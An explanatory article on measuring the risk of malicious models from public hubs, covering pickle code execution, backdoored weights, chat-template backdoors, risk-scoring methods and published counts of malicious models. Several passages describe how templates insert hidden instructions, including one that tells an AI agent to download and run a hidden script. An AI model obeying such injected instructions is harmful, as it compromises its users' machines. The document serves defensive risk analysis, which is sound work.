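# Quantitative risk assessment for machine learning supply chain security

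## How a malicious model reaches its users, and what a risk estimate is

Quantitative risk assessment for machine learning supply chains measures the risk to an organisation of downloading and running a trained model that someone built to do harm. Analysts estimate how often this will harm the organisation in a year and how much each incident will cost. They take most of their concepts from the much older study of industrial accidents, particularly those at nuclear reactors, but have few accident records of their own.

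Few organisations train large models from scratch. Most start from a model that someone else published on a model hub, a public site for downloading trained models. Hugging Face, one of the most popular hubs, hosts more than 2.1 million models, according to *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues, 2025). A malicious model is a model repository built to harm its users through its code, its files or its trained behaviour. Researchers have found malicious models on public hubs.

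### From training data to deployment

Suppose a company wants a language model to sort its customers' emails. A developer builds the model by collecting text, much of it from the web, and training a neural network on it. Training sets the weights, the millions or billions of numbers that determine how the network turns an input into an output. An attacker can interfere at this stage. The Coalition for Secure AI, in *Establish Risks and Controls for the AI Supply Chain* (2025), describes attackers who plant text on pages that web crawlers will later collect, and warns that one compromised software package in the developer's pipeline could silently alter the training data. An attacker can also take somebody else's finished model, train it a little further on poisoned examples and publish the result, all without access to the original developer's systems.

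The weights sit in storage between stages of training, and anyone with write access can change them. In the Coalition's example, a malicious insider exploits misconfigured permissions or missing cryptographic signatures, so the altered weights reach many applications undetected.

To publish the model, the developer has to save it in some file format. Three formats come up constantly in this field.

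Pickle is Python's general method for saving objects in memory to a file and loading them back. A pickle file is a sequence of instructions that Python carries out on loading, and the Python documentation's *pickle* page warns that a malicious file can run arbitrary code when loaded. Pickle is nonetheless the default format for weights in PyTorch, a popular framework, according to Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning*. The security firm Trail of Bits still called its use pervasive in *Fickling’s new AI/ML pickle file scanner* (2025).

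Hugging Face developed safetensors, a format for storing model weights, as an alternative to pickle. A safetensors file contains only arrays of numbers and a short description of them, so loading it does not run any code. Hugging Face advises users to adopt the format and to keep pickle files out of production.

GGUF is a file format that stores a model's weights, settings and chat template in a single file. The chat template is a small program that formats each prompt before the model processes it. GGUF is the dominant format for quantised models, whose weights are stored at lower precision so that they fit on smaller machines. In *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026) counted more than 1.8 million GGUF files in about 180,000 Hugging Face repositories in April 2026.

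Large developers usually release full-precision weights, and community members convert them to GGUF and upload the results. The company with the emails may therefore download its model from a stranger rather than the original developer, and that stranger can be an attacker. Fogel and colleagues point out that users treat a high download count as an informal sign of safety, and that no independent check compares the template in a converted file with the original. An attacker can also bypass the hub and send the file directly, for instance by email.

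A downloaded model file can take over a machine when it is loaded. A weights-only file is safer, but the user also needs code that defines the model's architecture. Digregorio and colleagues observe that a user who takes that code from an unverified source faces the original danger again. PyTorch Hub, a loading mechanism built into PyTorch, routinely runs a script from the model's repository. The same researchers examined Keras and Skops, two Python tools that are advertised as safer ways to load models and that describe models in JSON, a plain text format. They found six previously unknown vulnerabilities, each of which let an attacker run arbitrary code. The developers have since fixed the flaws, but an analyst would still be wrong to enter a zero for this step just because the company "only uses safe formats."

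After loading the model, the company will probably adapt it to its own data, test it and connect it to other systems. *Malicious AI Models Undermine Software Supply-Chain Security*, an article in *Communications of the ACM*, describes roughly this sequence. An attack that works through the model's answers will have had no visible effect by this point, but it can begin once customers' emails arrive.

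### Three kinds of malicious model

The attacks along this route fall into three kinds, which differ in what the attacker changes and in when the damage occurs.

| Kind | What the attacker changes | When it takes effect | What the attacker gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files or scripts that run code | A pickle file, or a script in the repository | Usually when the user loads the model | Control of the user's machine |
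| Backdoored weights | The weights, through poisoned training or direct editing | When a chosen trigger appears in the input | A wrong or hostile output |
| Hidden instructions in the chat template | The template; the weights stay as they were | When a chosen trigger appears in the prompt | A wrong or hostile output, or a hostile action by an AI agent |

Model files that run malicious code are ordinary malware in an unusual file format. Backdoored weights are trained parameters that make a model misbehave when a trigger appears and perform normally otherwise. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) warns, in guidance co-signed by agencies of seven other countries, that the complex structure of models can make such changes hard to detect before testing.

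The chat template, a late addition to the list, runs every time the model answers and can place text ahead of anything the user or operator has written. Fogel and colleagues altered templates so that a trigger phrase added hidden instructions to the prompt. Across eighteen models, average factual accuracy fell from 90% to 15% when the trigger was present and did not measurably change when it was absent. The altered files passed every automated security scan on Hugging Face. The researchers' demonstrations show that the attack works, but they don't measure how often anyone carries it out.

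Some cases fall between categories. The Australian guidance describes malware hidden in a model's weights, where antivirus software may not look. The malware does nothing until a program extracts and runs it, so for estimating harm it belongs with the code-running files. A template can belong there too, because in 2024 a flaw in one popular loading library let a template execute code on the host machine.

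Sorting the three kinds matters because exposure to each is measured differently. A file that runs code usually does its damage when it is first loaded, so the number of loads is a reasonable measure of exposure. A backdoor may sit in a production system for a year and act once, so the number of loads is nearly irrelevant. The analyst instead needs to know how many inputs the model handles and who can put a trigger into them.

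### Risk as a list of scenarios

What would it mean to state the company's risk? The standard answer comes from two engineers who worked on nuclear safety, Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*. They held that a risk analysis answers three questions: what can happen, how likely it is, and what the consequences are if it does. Each possible answer is a triplet of a scenario *s*, a probability *p* and a consequence *x*, and the risk is the whole set of them:

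R = {⟨sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ⟩}, i = 1, 2, …, N

A very short version for the company with the emails might look like this. The figures are invented, and the scenarios are mutually exclusive, as Kaplan and Garrick require.

| Scenario | Probability in one year | Loss | Probability of losing at least this much |
|---|---|---|---|
| A malicious file runs on an isolated test machine, which staff then wipe | 5% | $20,000 | 6.1% |
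| A malicious file steals cloud credentials from an engineer's laptop | 1% | $500,000 | 1.1% |
| A backdoored model in production leaks customer data for months | 0.1% | $10 million | 0.1% |

The last column is the running total of the probabilities, starting from the bottom row. Plotted against the losses, it gives what Kaplan and Garrick called a risk curve and security analysts usually call a loss exceedance curve.

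The expected loss is the sum of each probability times its loss, which is $1,000 + $5,000 + $10,000 = $16,000 a year. More than half of it comes from the rarest scenario, whose probability is also the hardest to estimate. If that probability is actually 1% rather than 0.1%, the expected loss rises to $106,000 a year.

No list of scenarios is ever complete. Critics raised this objection to an American study of reactor safety in the 1970s. Kaplan and Garrick agreed that the list was incomplete but rejected the implied conclusion that nobody should build reactors, since a risk analysis of any alternative would be incomplete in the same way. They proposed adding a row for everything nobody has thought of and estimating its probability from the evidence that nothing of the kind has happened so far. For malicious models, that row should be given a non-negligible probability, because a company that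 drew up its scenarios in 2024 would probably have left out instructions hidden in a chat template.

### Frequencies, probabilities and doubt about both

Everyday speech treats "how often" and "how likely" as one question. They come apart in two ways, and both matter for the estimates.

A frequency is a number of events per year, so it can exceed one, whereas a probability cannot. A large company, for example, might meet three malicious models a year. If events arrive independently at a steady rate of λ per year, the probability of at least one in a given year is 1 − e^(−λ). A rate of 3 gives 95%, a rate of 0.5 gives 39%, and a rate of 0.01 gives 0.995%. For rare events the frequency and the probability are nearly equal, so confusing them causes little error.

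The other difference is that Kaplan and Garrick reserved "frequency" for the outcome of repeated trials, which one could in principle measure, and "probability" for a degree of belief. To give belief a scale, they used a lottery basket with coupons numbered from 1 to 1,000. A probability of 0.632 means your confidence that a blind draw will produce a coupon numbered 632 or lower. The same scale applies to an event that will happen only once.

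Uncertainty about the world is distinct from uncertainty about one's own estimate. An analyst who knew that a company suffers 0.02 harmful incidents a year on average, or one every fifty years, still could not know whether one will happen next year. Risk analysts call this uncertainty aleatory. In practice the analyst does not know the rate either, and this second uncertainty is epistemic. Kaplan and Garrick expressed it by putting a probability distribution over the possible frequencies, an approach they called "probability of frequency". *The Words of Risk Analysis* (Kaplan, 1997) later described this approach as the most general and most useful way to state a likelihood.

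Suppose analyst A is sure that the rate is 0.02 incidents a year, while analyst B thinks it is 90% likely to be 0.002 and 10% likely to be 0.182. B's average is also 0.02, and both would put the chance of an incident next year at about 2%. If an incident then occurs, A's estimate stays the same because A was sure of the rate. B now considers the high rate about 90% likely, and B's average rises roughly eightfold, to 0.16. The two analysts started with the same average, but B knew much less about the rate, so only B had good reason to pay for more information.

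### Why the expected loss is not enough

Many engineers report risk as a single expected value, in money per year. TU Delft's textbook chapter *Definition of Risk* presents this usage alongside Kaplan and Garrick's more general definition. A single expected value can hide the difference between a rare, large loss and a smaller, certain one. Suppose one company has a 1% chance each year of losing $10 million and otherwise loses nothing, while another loses $100,000 every year. Both companies have an expected loss of $100,000 a year.

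For the company with the certain loss, a security control that costs $90,000 a year and stops the loss saves $10,000 a year, and the saving will appear in its accounts. If the company with the rare loss bought the same control, it would spend $900,000 over ten years, with a 90% chance that no incident would have happened even without the control. Whether the control is worth buying depends mostly on whether the company could survive a $10 million loss. If it has reserves of $5 million, it might sensibly pay an insurer well over $100,000 a year to take on the risk. A company with billions in the bank might carry the risk itself and buy neither the control nor insurance.

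Kaplan and Garrick rejected the common formula for risk, "probability times consequence", in favor of "probability and consequence". They defined risk as the whole curve of probability against size of loss. If the analyst is unsure of the frequencies, describing the risk takes a family of curves. They accepted that an analyst can reduce these curves to a single number by weighting each size of loss, but only by discarding a great deal of information.

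The mean is still a reasonable measure for an organisation that carries many small, unrelated risks, because its total loss each year stays close to the sum of the expected losses. Insurers rely on this. Malicious models fit the pattern poorly, since a single popular file can reach many of an insurer's customers at once.

### Calibration

An analyst can always produce a probability, but when there is little evidence, it depends mostly on the analyst's starting assumptions. Kaplan and Garrick argued that probabilities are needed precisely when data is scarce, and that two rational people with identical evidence must arrive at the same probability, though two analysts seldom have identical evidence.

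Calibration tests whether to believe stated probabilities by comparing them with observed frequencies. Of all the events to which a forecaster gives a 10% probability, about one in ten should happen. Calibration is a property of a long series of forecasts, so no single incident can confirm or refute it. A forecaster who gives every company the industry average may be perfectly calibrated, but their estimates don't help distinguish careful companies from careless ones.

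Risk estimates for rare events take a long time to test. Suppose an analyst gives each of a hundred companies a 1% chance of a harmful incident this year. If that figure is exactly right and incidents at different companies are independent, there is still a 37% chance that none of them has one. A year without incidents would therefore be weak evidence of whether the analyst was right or had overstated the risk several times over.

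Anyone can count the files on a model hub, and the hub can count downloads, but nobody can count the backdoors that have not yet been triggered. An assessor therefore has to decide whether each quantity in a risk estimate (how often, how likely, how costly and how sure) can be measured for malicious models or must be judged.

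## From risk scores to frequencies and losses

Security teams often rate threats on a scale from 0 to 10 without estimating how many incidents to expect each year. These scores are popular because teams can produce them without a record of past incidents. Several research groups have designed scoring methods for attacks on machine learning systems. A company that downloads models could apply these methods immediately, but it could not use the scores to set a budget.

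### How FRAME scores an attack

*FRAME* (Shapira, Shigol and Shabtai, 2025) presents a method for scoring each attack on a long list from 0 to 10 for a particular system. A developer who knows the system chooses a type of attacker, such as a customer or an employee, and fills in a questionnaire. The developer rates, from 0 to 1, how easily that attacker could meet various conditions, such as altering the training data, and how severe each kind of harm would be. A map made with expert help links every attack to the conditions it needs and the harms it can cause. The method also uses success rates from published experiments, which the researchers extracted from papers with ChatGPT-4o. They checked 50 of these records by hand and gave them an average accuracy score of 0.8.

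The calculation then runs as follows:

1. Multiply the ratings of all the conditions that an attack needs. The product is its raw feasibility.
2. Take the logarithm and rescale it, so that the most feasible attack on the list gets 1 and the least feasible gets 0.
3. Multiply by the attack's success rate in published experiments on similar systems. Shapira and colleagues call the result the likelihood.
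4. Multiply the likelihood by an impact rating between 0 and 1, and then by 10.

For attacks that can happen both digitally and physically, one method computes a likelihood for each route, L₁ and L₂, and combines them as 1 − (1 − L₁)(1 − L₂).

The printed formula for the impact rating appears to contain an error. It multiplies (1 − severity) across all harms, so a worse harm lowers the score, and a single harm with a severity of 0.9 gives an impact of 0.1. In the accompanying text, a worse harm raises the score, as it would if the formula subtracted the product from 1.

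Shapira and colleagues tried the method on six working systems, including a malware filter for email and a model that ranks product reviews for an online shop. For the shop, the chosen attacker was someone posing as a buyer, and the top threat, with a score of 5.98, was submitting many versions of a review to learn which ones rank highly. The systems' developers agreed with the rankings, and three specialists in attacks on machine learning gave the method an average of 9 out of 10 for accuracy. But the specialists saw the scores before rating them and answered as a group, so their rating is closer to one opinion than three. The researchers did not compare the scores with any record of real attacks.

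### Other scoring systems

Schröder and Breier (2024), in *RMF* (Risk Measurement Framework), tried to measure an attack instead of asking people to rate it. They trained a small neural network to recognise German road signs, then planted a backdoor by poisoning half the training images. Accuracy was 94% on the original data and 6% on the poisoned data. They described the attack with four measures: damage (4.62), attacker effort (21 steps), computing time (1,037 seconds) and hardware load (9% of a processor and about 8 gigabytes of graphics memory).

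Schröder and Breier left the four numbers separate because steps, seconds and megabytes have no common unit. Even the damage figure is doubtful. They subtracted each of four performance measures from 1 and added the results, but the measures in their table give 3.89, and no such sum can exceed 4. They also had no second attack to compare with the first. Some of their measures came from *Risk Management Framework for Machine Learning Security* (Breier, Baldwin and colleagues, 2020), which had proposed that organisations rate their own safeguards and combine the ratings into weighted scores for confidentiality, integrity and availability.

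The security foundation OWASP publishes a scoring system for AI agents, the AIVSS. Version 0.8 dates from 19 March 2026, according to the reference page *OWASP AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS)*. An assessor starts with a flaw's score under CVSS 4.0, a standard severity scale for software, and adjusts it for ten features of the agent, such as how independently it acts. Supply chain risk is eighth in OWASP's list of ten core risks for agents, which experts ranked from most to least severe.

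### Why an 8 is not twice a 4

Most risk scores are ordinal, which means they rank risks without measuring the gaps between them. Finishing places in a race are also ordinal, because the winner may finish a second or an hour ahead of the runner-up. OWASP includes a statistical caveat about this in its scoring method.

In FRAME, the same two scores can represent very different ratios of feasibility, depending on the range of attacks on the list. Suppose two attacks have the same success rate and the same impact, and raw feasibility runs from 0.5 for the easiest attack on the list to 0.0005 for the hardest. If the easiest attack scores 8, an attack that scores 4 is halfway down the logarithmic scale, at about 0.016, so the easiest attack is about 32 times as feasible. If the list ran only from 0.5 to 0.05, the same two scores would mean a ratio of about three.

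The rescaling also gives the easiest attack a feasibility of 1 regardless of how hard it is, so a new safeguard that made every attack ten times harder would leave that attack's score unchanged. The calculation also doesn't account for how often anyone attempts the attack, since a published success rate is the share of attempts that worked in a laboratory.

Costs fare no better. An impact rating of "very high" might mean $50,000 to one company and $50 million to another, and a team cannot add two 4s to make an 8. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, call methods of this type semi-quantitative, because they attach numbers to judgements that are otherwise qualitative. Ahi, Agrawal and Valizadeh (2026), in *Introducing the LLM Scalability Risk Index (LSRI) for Trustworthy AI*, are candid about their own index, which draws on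 supply chain threats among others. They offer it for comparing deployments and deny that it is a calibrated estimate of incident probability. (A higher value of their risk index means a safer system, which is another reason to read the definition before the number.)

Scores are still useful for ranking and triage. A team with 400 flagged models and time to examine 40 needs only a rough order, and a score that usually puts the worse models first will save the team a lot of work. But the team can't use the score to decide whether a safeguard costing $90,000 a year is worth buying.

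### FAIR: incidents per year and money per incident

For that decision the company needs a frequency and a loss. Factor Analysis of Information Risk, or FAIR, is a widely used way of breaking both into parts. Its central relation is:

loss event frequency = threat event frequency × susceptibility

Threat event frequency is how often per year the organisation meets an attempt, which here means a malicious model that it might use. Susceptibility is the probability that an attempt, once met, causes a loss. The loss event frequency is therefore the expected number of harmful incidents a year. If N is the number of incidents that actually happen in a year and X is the loss magnitude of each, then:

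annual loss = X₁ + X₂ + … + X_N

The sum is zero when N is zero. Analysts use Monte Carlo simulation to generate many possible years and keep the whole distribution of results, because the expected loss alone would not show how much the total varies from year to year.

Enríquez (2025), in *An Artificial Intelligence Value at Risk Approach*, gives an example in which criminals poison the data behind a system that makes decisions about people. He splits susceptibility into the attacker's capability and the defender's resistance, and an attempt succeeds when capability exceeds resistance. He splits loss magnitude into a direct loss and a possible fine. All his inputs are illustrative. The last column below uses the PERT formula, a shortcut for estimating the average that counts the most likely value four times and each extreme once.

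| Input | Minimum | Most likely | Maximum | PERT average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threat events per year | 1 | 5 | 10 | 5.17 |
| Attacker's capability | 20% | 50% | 80% | 50% |
| Defender's resistance | 10% | 20% | 30% | 20% |
| Direct loss per incident | $1,000 | $4,000 | $8,000 | $4,167 |
| Probability of a fine | 60% | 80% | 100% | 80% |
| Size of the fine | $4,000 | $8,000 | $14,000 | $8,333 |

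With these ranges, capability almost always exceeds resistance, so nearly every attempt succeeds. An incident costs on average $4,167 plus 80% of $8,333, or about $10,800, and 5.17 incidents cost about $56,000. Enríquez's simulation gave an average of $55,884. It also gave the spread, with one run in ten below $30,743 and one in ten above $87,879.

He then calculated a value at risk, which is normally the loss that a year has only a small chance, often 5%, of exceeding. But he first discarded the lowest and highest tenths of the simulated results, so about 14% of all the results would exceed his answer of $81,589, nearly three times the usual 5%. The error is modest here because the simulated losses are not heavy-tailed. For malicious models, where one rare incident may account for most of the expected loss, discarding the worst tenth of years would remove most of the risk.

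### A chain for malicious models

FAIR is general enough to cover a stolen laptop. For a company that takes models from a hub, its two frequency factors expand into five:

harmful incidents per year = models taken from the hub per year × share malicious × P(passes screening) × P(loaded in a way that triggers it) × P(causes loss)

The values in this example are invented.

| Factor | Example | Data it needs |
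|---|---|---|
| Models taken from the hub per year | 500 | Download logs, including downloads by automated tools |
| Share malicious | 1 in 1,000 | Counts of malicious models, corrected for scanner errors, among the sort of models that the company chooses |
| P(passes screening) | 30% | Tests of the company's own scanner on known malicious models |
| P(loaded in a way that triggers it) | 30% | Records of file formats, loading settings and the machines that staff use |
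| P(causes loss) | 20% | Incident reports, and an inventory of the data and credentials within reach |

The first two factors give a threat event frequency of 0.5 a year. The other three give a susceptibility of 1.8%. Their product is a loss event frequency of 0.009 a year, or about one harmful incident every 111 years. At an average loss of $500,000 per incident, the expected loss is $4,500 a year.

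The share of this company's model downloads that are malicious can differ from the prevalence of malicious models on the hub, which counts every model equally, including the great majority that the company would never use. The company's share could be far below the hub's prevalence if its engineers download only famous models from verified developers, or well above it if they prefer obscure conversions by anonymous uploaders.

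This version of the chain suits files that run code when a user loads them. The number of loads matters little for backdoored weights and chat templates, so for these the first factor becomes the number of models in service, and the fourth becomes the probability that the trigger reaches the model during the year. An analyst should therefore calculate a separate chain for each kind of malicious model and add the incident frequencies.

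### An earlier chain, from astronomy

The Drake equation estimates the number of detectable civilisations in the galaxy by multiplying seven factors, such as the rate at which stars form. *A Modified Drake Equation for Assessing Adversarial Risk to Machine Learning Models* (Kalin, Noever and colleagues, 2021) adapts it to estimate the number of successful attacks on a deployed model. The paper's factors are the size of the organisation behind the model, how openly it published the model, the number of parameters, how close the model comes to the best performance in its category, the quality of the training data, the share of queries that return an answer, and how long attackers have had access.

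The result was 14.4 for the language model T5 and 5.8 for GPT-3. These numbers are hard to interpret because their unit is author-years. Kalin and colleagues measured the size of an organisation by the number of authors and access in years, and all their other factors are fractions. In the chain for malicious models, multiplying models per year by probabilities gives incidents per year, which somebody could in principle count.

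Kalin and colleagues described their inputs as best guesses and asked what would happen if the factors were strongly correlated. In their own results, openness of publication and the share of queries answered had a correlation of 1.000 across the rated models, so the two factors carried almost the same information. GPT-3 scored 0.5 on both, which cut its total to a quarter. Counting that information once would have doubled its total to 11.6.

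### Factors that depend on one another

Multiplying the probabilities is exact, even when the factors are correlated, as long as each probability is conditional on all the steps before it. P(causes loss), for example, must be the probability that a malicious model causes loss given that it has already passed screening and taken effect. But in practice an analyst takes one figure from a scanner test and another from incident reports, and each is an average over a different mix of attacks.

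Suppose, ignoring the loading step, that crude attackers produce 90% of malicious models and skilled attackers produce 10%. Crude models pass screening 5% of the time and, if they pass, cause a loss 10% of the time. For skilled attackers' models, the rates are 80% and 70%. Averaged over all malicious models, 12.5% pass screening and 16% would cause a loss if they passed. Multiplying these averages gives a 2% chance of loss, but the true figure is 0.9 × 0.05 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.7, or about 6%. Multiplying the averages understates the risk threefold because most of the models that pass screening come from skilled attackers, whose models are more likely to cause a loss.

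A Bayesian network represents such connections as a diagram in which each uncertain quantity is a node and arrows run from causes to effects. Each node has a table giving the probabilities of its values for each combination of its causes' values. In this example, arrows would run from the attacker's skill to the nodes for passing screening and causing loss. Wang, Neil and Fenton rebuilt FAIR in this form in *A Bayesian network approach for cybersecurity risk assessment implementing and extending the FAIR model* (2020).

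The network also updates every node when evidence arrives. If the company learns that a malicious model has passed its scanner, the probability that a skilled attacker built it rises from 10% to 64%, and the probability of a loss rises from 6% to 48%. A plain product of averages can't be updated this way. Touzet and colleagues recommend Bayesian networks, among other techniques, for AI risk, and observe that published attempts to quantify it tend to neglect dependence.

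The network needs more probabilities than the simple chain. A node with four yes-or-no causes needs 16, where the chain needs one. If analysts have to guess all 16, the network will look more scientific than the chain but may be no more accurate.

Even in a simple spreadsheet, the estimates of the share of models that are malicious and of P(passes screening) are linked, because researchers often count malicious models with the same scanners that companies use to screen downloads. A scanner that catches 90% of malicious models misses one for every nine it finds, while a scanner that catches 10% misses nine for every one it finds. For the same number of confirmed detections, the number of malicious models that pass screening therefore differs by a factor of 81. An analyst who overrates the scanner will set both estimates too low, and the two errors multiply.

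### From a taxonomy to a frequency

An analyst needs a list of what can go wrong before estimating how often it will happen. *Standardized Threat Taxonomy for AI Security, Governance, and Regulatory Compliance* (Huwyler, 2025) proposes a standard list for Monte Carlo simulation. It groups 53 threats into nine domains, one of which is the supply chain, and links each domain to types of loss such as legal costs or damage to reputation. An analyst picks the relevant threats, turns each into a concrete scenario, assigns it distributions for frequency and impact, and simulates total losses to decide how much money to hold in reserve.

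To test the list, Huwyler classified 133 incidents that the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports, received between 30 May and 17 November 2025. Every incident fitted somewhere. Misuse accounted for 81 of them, unreliable outputs for 36 and the supply chain for seven. (Elsewhere in the same paper he names unreliable outputs and biases as the most prevalent failures, which these counts contradict.)

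A perfect classification rate shows that every reported incident fits somewhere on the list. It does not validate any frequency, because Huwyler did not predict how many incidents of each type would occur. Some incidents could also fit in more than one place. His supply chain domain includes compromised pre-trained models, and his poisoning domain includes tainted open-source models, so a malicious model from a hub could go under either. Two careful analysts could therefore report different supply chain totals from the same incidents, and a simulation that included both threats could count the same loss twice.

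The seven cases make up 5% of reported incidents, a share that would fall if people reported more deepfakes, so 5% is not an organisation's risk. Estimating that risk means dividing the number of incidents by the organisation-years of exposure. Seven incidents in 171 days is about 15 a year, which would be 1.5% per organisation per year if a thousand organisations were exposed, or 0.0015% if a million were. Huwyler suspects that biases and drift (the gradual loss of accuracy as the world changes) are underreported because companies keep such failures to themselves. Companies that have run a malicious model may well keep quiet too, or may not have noticed.

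### Does multiplying guesses help?

The product of five guesses is still a guess, even if its decimal places make it look more reliable. In the example chain, the company can count its downloads, which leaves four uncertain factors. Suppose each has a 90% chance of lying within a factor of three of its stated value. If the errors are independent and follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the product has a 90% chance of lying within a factor of nine. The estimate of one incident in 111 years then becomes a range from one in 12 years to one in 1,000 years. If all four errors are in the same direction, which the shared scanner error might make more likely, the estimate could be off by a factor of 81.

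Estimating each factor separately shows where people disagree, whereas a single overall guess hides the same uncertainty. Suppose a second analyst puts the frequency at 0.0003 incidents a year instead of 0.009. With only these totals, the two analysts could do little more than argue about whose judgment is better. Comparing their factors shows that they differ only on the fourth, how often engineers load a harmful file unsafely. The first analyst assumed 30% of the time, and the second assumed 1%, believing that engineers open new models only in isolated environments. The company can settle most of this thirtyfold difference within a week by checking its machines. Kalin and colleagues similarly defended their equation as a way to identify which data are worth collecting.

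The reply is good when the company can observe the disputed factor. It is weaker for the share that is malicious, because two analysts may find that they disagree only about undetected backdoors, and the company has no log that would settle the question.

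## How many malicious models are found on public hubs

The example chain assumed that one in 1,000 of the company's models is malicious. Several published counts could replace this invented figure, but they differ widely. In Protect AI's *4M Models Scanned* (2025), the number of flagged models, which are those a scanner marked as unsafe or suspicious, equals about 3.7% of the repositories Protect AI had scanned on Hugging Face. *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) describes a search of every public model repository on Hugging Face that found five malicious models, or about 1.5 per million. A company that takes 500 models a year would receive about 18 malicious models a year at Protect AI's rate, but one every 1,300 years at Düzgün's.

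The rates differ by a factor of about 24,000. Both could be accurate, because Protect AI and Düzgün examined different files and counted different things.

### Six counts

Protect AI, which sells a scanner called Guardian, has scanned Hugging Face's models in partnership with the hub since October 2024. By 1 April 2025 it had examined 4.47 million model versions in 1.41 million repositories and identified 352,000 "unsafe/suspicious" issues in 51,700 models. Flagged models had about seven issues each on average, so dividing issues by repositories, which gives 25%, does not give the share of models flagged. Protect AI's *Taking Security at Face Value* describes an earlier scan of more than 400,000 models, which found 3,354 that used functions able to run arbitrary code. Hugging Face's own scanner had not marked 1,347 of them as unsafe.

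The academic paper *Models Are Codes* (2024) reports 91 malicious models and nine malicious dataset-loading scripts among more than 705,000 models and 176,000 datasets. The scan used MalHug, a detection pipeline built by the researchers and deployed at the Chinese financial technology company Ant Group. The paper describes attacks that include stealing credentials and opening a remote connection to the attacker.

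The remaining counts come from 2026 and concern chat templates, mostly in GGUF files. In January, Hodgkinson analysed the templates of about 156,000 GGUF models for the data analysis company Splunk and found nothing malicious (*Trust at Inference Time*). The developer of *Canary*, a template scanner, reported 24 malicious templates in an audit of 185,000 GGUF models. Düzgün's search followed on 26 November.

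| Count | Scanned | What the scan could detect | What counted as a finding | Findings | Per million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protect AI, earlier scan | Over 400,000 models | Code in several file formats | Any function able to run arbitrary code | 3,354 | About 8,400 |
| *Models Are Codes*, 2024 | Over 705,000 models | Code in models | Code that the researchers judged malicious | 91 | 129 |
| Protect AI, April 2025 | 1.41 million repositories | Code in many file formats | Anything unsafe or suspicious, whatever the intent | 51,700 | 36,700 |
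| Hodgkinson, January 2026 | 156,838 GGUF models | Text of chat templates | Hidden harmful instructions | 0 | 0 |
| *Canary*, 2026 | 185,000 GGUF models | Templates that run code or manipulate answers | A dangerous construct in a template | 24 | 130 |
| Düzgün, November 2026 | 3,273,389 repositories | Chat templates, and extra bytes at the end of GGUF files | A model built to attack its user | 5 | 1.5 |

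Nearly everyone in the table has a scanner to promote, so the headlines need careful reading. Protect AI sells one, Düzgün and Canary's developer each built one, and a bank in the Ant Group helped to fund the MalHug research. Düzgün presents 2,428 downloads as more than 2,400 victims in the title, but acknowledges in the text that downloads are not people. Hodgkinson's count of zero is harder to explain by commercial interest, although it did let Splunk show its own software handling a large dataset.

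### Able to run code, suspicious or hostile

Protect AI treats any ability to run arbitrary code as unsafe, regardless of the author's intent, because attackers can disguise harmful code so that reading it may not reveal its purpose. This rule makes sense for screening downloads, since a cautious company may want to block every file that could run code. But the number of files it flags is a poor estimate of how many models are malicious, because many legitimate models contain code.

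JFrog (2025), which sells competing scanners, analysed the models on Hugging Face that pickle scanning had marked "unsafe" and judged more than 96% of them to be false positives. Many contained a call to getattr, a Python function that fetches a named part of an object. Attackers can use it to reach a dangerous command, but popular machine learning libraries also use it routinely. Scanners had marked at least 28,000 other models "suspicious", including a legitimate one with 3 million downloads a month.

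JFrog uses the figure of 96% for two different claims. It says that 96% of the existing flags are false, which would leave 40 real threats among 1,000 flagged models. It also says that its own scanner eliminates 96% of the false positives. If both are true, the scanner would remove about 922 of the 960 false positives and leave 38, so nearly half of its remaining flags would be wrong.

Even people who read the code closely can disagree about intent. Protect AI found a model whose hidden code contacted a web address, downloaded a program and ran it, which few would call harmless. JFrog attributes "clear malicious intent" to another model, whose code opens the Windows calculator. Security researchers traditionally open the calculator as a harmless way to prove that they can run a command. JFrog is right that an attacker could substitute a worse command, but whoever built this model probably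 meant no harm, so it doesn't belong in a count of malicious models.

Whether a file can run code may depend on the software that opens it. Of the 24 templates that Canary's developer reported, 20 try to run code on the user's machine. According to JFrog, the only publicly known way for a GGUF template to do this works only on versions of one loading library older than 0.2.72. A user with a newer version could load such a file safely, though its author may still have meant harm. The other four templates change what the model tells the user without running code. The developer advertises "zero false positives" but also says the findings are prompts for review and do not prove that a model is malicious.

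### The five models of November 2026

Düzgün published the results through Malspark, a security research project. All five models were GGUF files from two accounts, Mir2k and timdedid. The uploaders advertised them as "uncensored" or similar, meaning that the models had been altered to refuse fewer requests.

Mir2k uploaded two models, on 22 and 24 November. Each file had a Windows program appended after the weights, where the usual software for running GGUF models never reads. The program is a remote access trojan, which lets an attacker control the machine. ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026) reports that the trojan steals browser passwords, records keystrokes and webcam images, and mines cryptocurrency when the machine is idle.

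Both chat templates were harmless at first. On 26 November Mir2k replaced them with templates containing an instruction to begin every answer with a line of PowerShell, a Windows command language. A user who pasted that line into PowerShell would extract the trojan from the model file and start it. Loading the model did not start the trojan, and anyone who had downloaded the model before 26 November had the trojan but not the new template.

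The account timdedid uploaded three identical copies of a small model on 21 and 22 November. Whenever a user's message contained the words "What is", its template inserted a fake system instruction for an AI agent to download a script and run it in a hidden window. The attack could work only if the agent had permission to run commands and the model followed the instruction. Düzgün could not recover the script, so its purpose is unknown.

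Fogel and colleagues had shown in the laboratory that hidden template instructions work, and in January Hodgkinson still considered them a plausible but unexploited risk. Düzgün's five models show that people have used them on a public hub. The German site KIberblick provides a partial independent check in *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026). On 29 November it confirmed that Hugging Face had disabled all five repositories, but it found a copy still available from Ollama, another source of models. The copy's digital fingerprint matched that of one of Düzgün's malicious files.

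Even the total of five depends on the unit counted, because the five repositories held three distinct model files and came from two accounts. Mir2k had also created 12 empty repositories named after expected models from well-known developers, presumably to fill later, which would bring the total to 17. For an analyst estimating how often attackers strike, the number of accounts, two, is probably the most useful, since a third copy of the same file adds little information about how many attackers there are.

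### What the search could not have found

Düzgün checked 3.27 million repositories for malicious chat templates and for extra bytes at the end of GGUF files. These checks would miss backdoored weights, as well as attacks in pickle files or in Python scripts that the user runs to load the model. The five findings are therefore a count of certain GGUF attacks, not of all malicious models on Hugging Face.

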